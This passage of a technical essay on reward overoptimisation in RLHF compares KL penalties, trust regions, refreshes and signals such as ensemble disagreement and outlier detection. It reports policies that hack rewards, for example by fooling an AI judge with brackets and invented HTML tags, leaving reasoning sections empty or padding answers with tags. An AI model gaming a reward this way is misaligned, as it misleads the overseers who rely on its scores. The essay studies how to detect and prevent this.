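| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, AI judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
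| GSM8K, rule | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The benefit was largest with the AI judge, a small language model that scored each response from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the correct answer. Without regularization, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Policies got undeserved high scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and invented HTML tags.

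A rule that checks answers was harder to exploit, but it could still distort learning. On MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy on the hardest fifth fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000 of unregularized training, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose slightly. With gradient regularization, accuracy rose on both the hardest and easiest fifths.

These are good results for a method that puts no limit on distance, although the models were small and only some of the experiments had repeat runs. Across three reward models for the 1.5-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm policy, gradient regularization had its clearest advantage when the reward model was weak, while reference resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

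The theory is less secure than the results because it assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed. It also assumes that similar answers have similar true rewards, which may not hold in mathematics. Gradient regularization may also favour optima that are flat but wrong. For example, if a reward model overrates flattery however it is phrased, all flattering answers get similarly high scores and the penalty does not push the policy away from them. Ackermann and colleagues did not observe this failure but warn that it could happen.

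### Why reasoning models often train without a KL penalty

With a rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the accuracy of the smaller GSM8K model from 52.1% to 44.2%. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the penalty keeps a policy close to the answers on which a learned reward model is accurate. They see no need for it when the reward is a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one, because such a rule has no training data for the policy to move away from.

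Developers also omit the penalty for practical reasons. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, omits it because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the reference model would not fit in the memory of two GPUs alongside the policy. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that Skywork-OR1's developers found the penalty held their policy so close to the reference that its scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *MiMo* (2025) report that training remained stable without the penalty.

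Other developers keep the penalty, often for reasons unrelated to reward errors. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) varies the penalty's strength by subject and makes it weak or zero for mathematics. *Scaling Up RL* keeps a small penalty partly to preserve variety in the model's answers. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar collapse in GRPO when rewards were sparse. The penalty in that experiment measured distance from the rollout policy, so it acted as a trust region.

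A penalty can also preserve abilities that the reward does not test. *APO* (2025) found that a model trained on visual reasoning learned faster without the penalty but did worse on general benchmarks. However, a fixed reference can't preserve what the policy learns later. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), retraining on the policy's own earlier successes preserved new mathematical abilities better than a KL penalty did.

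A rule is still an imperfect measure of the goal when the penalty is removed. Shang and colleagues point out that mathematics checkers usually ignore intermediate steps and can misread an answer's format, and that a program can pass every unit test and still contain errors. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model sometimes earned its format reward with an empty reasoning section. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses simply contained extra tags. A rule applies in the same way to every policy, but a new policy can produce answers that the rule's designers never considered.

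It is unclear how much a KL penalty would help in such cases. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against an AI judge that scored responses without reasoning first. None of the penalties tried, with β between 0.001 and 0.1, stopped the policy from exploiting the judge. On GSM8K, by contrast, the KL penalty raised accuracy with an AI judge from 1.9% to 55.5%. That judge could see the correct answer, which may have made it harder to fool with answers close to the reference policy's.

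### Does the problem lie in generalization?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a more basic objection to blaming approximation for overoptimisation. He argues in the online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. On this view, maximising a proxy is safe if it is slightly wrong everywhere, but dangerous if it is accurate in some places and wildly wrong in others.

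A short proof supports the first part. Let u be the true utility and u′ a proxy that is never wrong by more than ε. If x′ maximises the proxy and x\* maximises the true utility, then

u(x′) ≥ u′(x′) − ε ≥ u′(x\*) − ε ≥ u(x\*) − 2ε.

Optimising the proxy as hard as possible therefore costs at most 2ε, and distance does not appear in the bound.

The other participant in the dialogue replies that, at 20, he tried to maximise the number of pages he read per day and ended up choosing lighter books. The measure failed because it left out much of what he cared about, not because easy books were an unusual case to which it didn't generalise.

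The earlier example of three answers with true rewards of (0.8, 1.0, 0) and proxy rewards of (1.0, 0.8, 0) supports both sides. The proxy is never wrong by more than 0.2, yet optimising it first raises the true reward to 0.89 and then lowers it to 0.80. Overoptimisation can therefore happen even when the proxy's error is small everywhere. But the final true reward is only 0.2 below the best possible, which is within Wentworth's limit of 0.4. His argument rules out a much larger loss but still allows this decline.

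A defender of local methods can accept the proof and apply it to a smaller region. The line 3 + 2(x − 1) is within 0.01 of the curve 4x − x² for any x between 0.9 and 1.1, so maximising the line over that range finds a point where the curve is at most 0.02 below its maximum there. Between −1 and 3 the error reaches 4, and the guarantee is too loose to be useful. A trust region keeps the optimiser where the proxy is accurate. For a curved goal such as variety, this restriction is necessary even with unlimited data.

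Even on this defence, distance is only a rough guide to where the proxy is accurate. Wentworth accepts that the proxy can be less accurate where it and the true utility are both very low, which is similar to Shang and colleagues' result about below-average scores. The other participant accepts that the worst failures occur where there is too little data to determine the proxy.

They disagree more about how well human ratings work in familiar situations. Wentworth expects serious problems even from mild optimisation of ratings, because people misjudge their own experiences. He gives the example of a day at a theme park, where queues take up 95% of the time but only about 30% of his memories. If ratings are already wrong about ordinary behaviour, keeping the policy close to its starting point does not correct them, and a refresh that collects more of the same ratings will reproduce the error.

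## How can one tell that a policy has moved too far?

All four remedies require developers to choose a number in advance, such as a KL limit, a penalty strength or the time between refreshes. The right choice depends on reward errors they can't see. A similar problem arises in numerical optimisation, where the simple solution is to take a step, measure the result and use it to set the size of the next step.

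### Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain

A numerical trust-region method builds a simple model of a function around the current point, usually a straight line or a quadratic, and finds the best step within a certain radius. It then evaluates the function at the new point and calculates

ρ = actual gain / predicted gain.

*Sensitivity of trust-region algorithms to their parameters* (Gould, Orban and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual rule. If ρ is below 0.25, the algorithm rejects the step and tries a step half as long. If ρ is between 0.25 and 0.75, it accepts the step and keeps the radius. If ρ is 0.75 or more, it accepts the step and lets the next one be twice as long. *Trust-Region Methods*, a textbook chapter by Nocedal and Wright, gives a variant that enlarges the radius only if the last step was as long as the radius.

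On the curve 4x − x², the tangent at x = 1 predicts a gain of 2s for a step of length s. The actual gain is 2s − s², so ρ, the ratio of actual to predicted gain, is 1 − s/2. A step of 2 has a predicted gain of 4 and an actual gain of zero, so the algorithm rejects it and, without measuring the curvature, tries a step of 1. That step has a ρ of 0.5 and lands on the peak.

If the error grows with the square of the step, ρ is 0.5 at the best point along the line, 0.75 halfway there, and 0.25 one and a half times as far out. The usual thresholds are therefore sensible, but Gould and colleagues found better ones when they tried 3,960 combinations of settings on 24 problems. The standard settings took an average of 20.6 steps, while the best took 14.8 and enlarged the radius only when ρ was at least 0.99. These tests used exact function values. With noisy measurements, sampling error alone could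 move ρ across such a strict threshold.

Researchers have applied the test to ordinary reinforcement learning. *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) uses the ratio ρ to compare the objective with the surrogate and adjusts the radius accordingly. *Stochastic Dimension-reduced Second-order Methods for Policy Optimization* (2023) defines the same ratio but reports that the radius is hard to adjust in practice, so it adjusts a penalty instead. In both cases a program computes the reward, so measuring the actual gain requires only more simulation, whereas in RLHF it requires human judgments.

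### A version for reward models

No one appears to have published a version of this test for RLHF, at least in 2025 or 2026, so the following procedure is a proposal.

1. For each of n prompts, sample one answer from the policy before the step and one from the policy after it.
2. Calculate the reward model's predicted probability that the new answer wins, σ(r(new) − r(old)), and average it over the prompts.
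3. Ask raters which answer is better, without telling them which policy wrote it.
4. Divide the new policy's actual lead over 50% by its predicted lead.

If the reward model predicts a win rate of 56% and raters prefer the new answers 53% of the time, ρ is (53 − 50)/(56 − 50), or 0.5.

The comparison should be with the policy just before the step, because large true gains early in training can hide a later lack of progress. In the earlier example of rare exploits, the policy at 0.91 nats had an estimated gain of 1.44 and a true gain of 0.87 since the start of training. The ratio of true to estimated gain was 0.60, which looks acceptable. But between 0.66 and 0.91 nats, the estimated gain rose by 0.24 and the true gain by only 0.02, a ratio of 0.08.

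A low ratio has two possible causes, and developers can tell them apart by taking a shorter step. As the step shrinks, ρ approaches 1 if the reward model has the right slope and the goal is curved, but stays low if the slope is wrong. In Gauthier and colleagues' kind of collapse, the retrained line still has a slope of 2 when the answer already has the ideal amount of detail. The ratio for a further step of length s is then −s/2, which is negative however short the step, so the developers need to refresh the reward model. They can use the labels from the test for this, but they will then need new labels for the next test.

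Win rates also don't measure how much better or worse an answer is. A policy that makes 90% of answers slightly better and the other 10% dangerous would win 90% of comparisons. Raters would have to record serious failures separately.

### How many labels the test needs

The standard error of a win rate p measured from n independent comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.5/√n near 50%. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point therefore takes about 2,500 comparisons. Having five people judge the same 500 pairs would not be enough, because their judgements of a pair are not independent samples of the policy's answers.

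Dividing by the predicted lead magnifies this error. In the example with win rates of 56% and 53%, 2,500 comparisons give ρ a standard error of 0.01/0.06, or 0.17. The range within two standard errors of 0.5 is 0.17 to 0.83, so the result doesn't show whether to shorten, keep or lengthen the step.

The next table shows how many comparisons it takes to establish that a lead exists, and how many it takes to measure ρ precisely enough to distinguish a value of 0.5 from both thresholds. Both columns use a margin of two standard errors.

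| Predicted lead over 50% | To show that a lead of this size exists | To measure ρ to within 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 1,600 |
| 5 points | 400 | 6,400 |
| 2 points | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 1 point | 10,000 | 160,000 |

For small steps, the lead is proportional to step length. Halving every step therefore quadruples the labels needed per test and doubles the number of tests, so the total number of labels rises eightfold. A developer could run the test at a few checkpoints, for example before each refresh, but running it after every update would take too many labels.

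Small human evaluations can't settle whether a policy has moved too far. Dou and colleagues ran several rounds of reinforcement learning, adapting the reward model between rounds without new labels. They then asked people to compare each round's policy with the supervised model on 100 prompts. On harmlessness prompts, the policy won 72% of comparisons after the third round and 68% after the fourth. Each figure has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the drop is weak evidence that the fourth round made the policy worse.

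### Making small steps easier to test

Most of the noise in testing a small step comes from differences between answers that are unrelated to the step. *Stochastic Trust-Region Methods for Over-parameterized Models* (2026) reduces similar noise by calculating the actual and predicted gains on the same random sample of data. For a language model, developers could make the old and new policies give the same answer as often as possible. They would draw an answer from the old policy and keep it as the new policy's answer with probability min(1, new probability / old probability). Otherwise, they would draw a replacement from the answers that have gained probability, in proportion to the gain. Each policy's answers would still have the correct distribution, and raters would need to see only the pairs that differ.

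Suppose a step changes one answer in ten, and the new answer wins 60% of those comparisons. If identical answers count as ties, the overall win rate is 51%. Detecting the 60% win rate among the changed answers takes about 100 labels, whereas detecting the 51% win rate with independent samples takes about 10,000.

By Pinsker's inequality, a step of 0.01 nats per answer changes at most 7% of answers in this way. After several nats, nearly every answer may differ, and the saving disappears. The saving is also smaller if most of the changes are irrelevant, such as swapped synonyms.

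Frank-Wolfe updates allow an even simpler way to save labels. If the true objective is an average over answers, mixing in 5% of a candidate policy produces 5% of the candidate's own gain over the old policy. Raters can therefore compare the candidate directly with the old policy before mixing. The difference they must detect, whether a gain or a loss, is then 20 times as large, so the test needs about 1/400 as many labels.

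### Stopping when an evaluation score falls

The closest published method for RLHF uses the actual gain but not the predicted one. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that shared computing platforms stop a training run when its score on a separate evaluation falls twice in a row, and keep the best earlier version of the model.

In the simulations, 60% of RLHF runs peaked partway through and then declined, while the rest kept improving. The stopping rule caught 99% of the declining runs and stopped only 1.5% of the improving ones. A rule based on when the training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the declining runs and stopped 25% of the improving ones. Checking after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computation, but checking after every 30% saved less than 1%.

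Zhang and colleagues wrote the simulated curves themselves, so these figures don't show how well the rule would work on real training runs. The rule would stop many healthy runs that level off, because if the true score is flat and the noise in each evaluation is independent, three successive scores are in falling order one time in six. Stopping those runs would do little harm, though. A greater danger is that the evaluation shares the reward model's mistakes, in which case its score would keep rising along with the proxy.

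### Reward-model accuracy on current answers

A less demanding use of fresh labels is to check how often the reward model correctly ranks pairs of the current policy's answers. This shows whether the reward model still works on the answers the policy now gives. Accuracy can fall by 10 percentage points or more as a policy moves, and about 400 labels are enough to measure it with a standard error of 2.4 points. In Ackermann and colleagues' two-dimensional task, this accuracy fell quickly before the true reward declined.

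The reward model's accuracy can also fall harmlessly because a policy's answers often become more alike and so harder to rank. Dou and colleagues measured shrinking score gaps, which can be detected without labels but are ambiguous for the same reason.

High accuracy can be misleading too. In the example of rare exploits, 8% of answers are exploits when the true reward peaks, so about 15% of random pairs contain one exploit and one ordinary answer. A reward model that ranks all of these pairs wrongly and the rest correctly is still about 85% accurate. That is well above the 60% to 75% typical of small reward models in experiments, yet any further optimisation would lower the true reward. Comparing answers from before and after an optimisation step is a better test, because it focuses on what the optimiser has changed.

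### Disagreement within an ensemble

If several reward models give the same answer very different scores, this suggests that the training data did not determine the right score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They then optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against the lowest of the five scores, or against the average minus a penalty for disagreement. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the data, and in the noisy version of the experiment the researchers flipped 25% of its labels.

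With best-of-n sampling, neither cautious method overoptimised, even at 12,500 samples per prompt, whereas the plain average did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. These results show that disagreement between reward models contains information about their errors, but Coste and colleagues used it to change the reward and did not test whether it could warn of overoptimisation.

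Disagreement among reward models can't reveal a mistake they all share. If raters consistently prefer flattery, for example, all the models will overrate it and agree with one another. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model does not overrate the answer, and models trained on the same data from the same pretrained network are likely to share many mistakes. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, disagreement reflects only 20% of the error variance, and averaging five models removes only 16% of it. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

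Disagreement also helps developers decide what to label. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes how early RLHF systems sent raters the comparisons on which an ensemble disagreed most. These labels are useful for refreshing the reward model, but they are not a random sample, so they would give a biased estimate of ρ unless developers reweighted them.

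### Outliers in the reward model's internal space

A different kind of warning sign is that the policy gives answers unlike any from the supervised model. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM that compresses each answer into a short vector. The training objective rewards vectors that predict human preferences and penalises any other information they keep about the answer.

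1. Compute the vectors of many answers from the supervised model, and find their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each answer s from the current policy, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ), which measures distance in standard deviations and allows for correlations.
3. Flag the answer if a vector from the supervised model would be this far out less than 1% of the time, assuming a normal distribution.
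4. Report the share of answers flagged.

With two-dimensional vectors, the chance of exceeding a distance D is exp(−D²/2), so the method would flag answers more than 3.03 standard deviations out.

Miao and colleagues tested this on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When they trained policies against an ordinary reward model, the flagged share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for the policies' answers declined late in these runs. InfoRM can therefore monitor a policy that trains on a different reward model. However, the signal depends on InfoRM's compressed vectors. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space did not reliably correspond to reward hacking.

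GPT-4 identified the hacked answers from a list of known patterns, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the experiments don't show whether a new kind of exploit would be an outlier. An exploit that the supervised model already produces would not be one. Conversely, an answer could be an outlier because it is much better than anything the supervised model writes.

### Gradient size and KL divergence

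Measuring the size of the policy gradient or the KL divergence requires no labels and no extra model beyond the reference. Ackermann and colleagues recorded gradient size while training a small model on school mathematics with an AI judge. Gradient size rose as the model's true accuracy fell and it began to fool the judge. They also used gradient size as a regularizer.

However, the gradient also rose after each reference reset, so a rise is not specific to reward hacking. A small gradient does not prove safety either, since the policy may have settled on a flat but wrong optimum.

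A sudden jump in KL divergence is a good reason to look at the policy's answers. But the safe distance varies so much between runs that a given KL divergence means little unless developers are repeating an earlier run with the same setup.

These cheaper signs are most useful for deciding when to pay for labels. If any of them jumps, developers could compare the current policy with an earlier one. They would still need some comparisons on a fixed schedule, because every sign can miss an error. A sign also becomes less trustworthy once training optimises it. For example, a policy rewarded for keeping an ensemble in agreement may find answers that all the reward models overrate.

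### The four remedies compared

Each remedy needs a different check because it leaves a different error uncontrolled.

| Remedy | What it holds fixed | What it leaves unchecked | Cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region | The largest change in one update, if the algorithm enforces the limit | Total drift over many updates, and errors in the reward model | Little extra computation, but slower learning under a strict limit | Distance from the original policy keeps growing while raters stop preferring the newer answers |
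| KL penalty | The reference policy and the price of moving away from it | Which answers gain probability, including exploits that the reference already produces | Memory for the reference model, and improvements that the penalty prevents | The proxy reward rises at a modest KL divergence, but the win rate against the reference falls |
| Frank-Wolfe update | At least a share 1 − α of each answer's old probability in one update | Whether the candidate policy exploits the reward model, and drift over many updates | A full search for a new policy in every round, and storage for the mixture | Raters prefer the old policy's answers to the candidate's |
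| Refresh | Nothing about the policy; it updates the reward model | Movement between refreshes, and mistakes in the raters' own judgements | New labels, retraining and sometimes restarting the policy | ρ stays low even for short steps after retraining |
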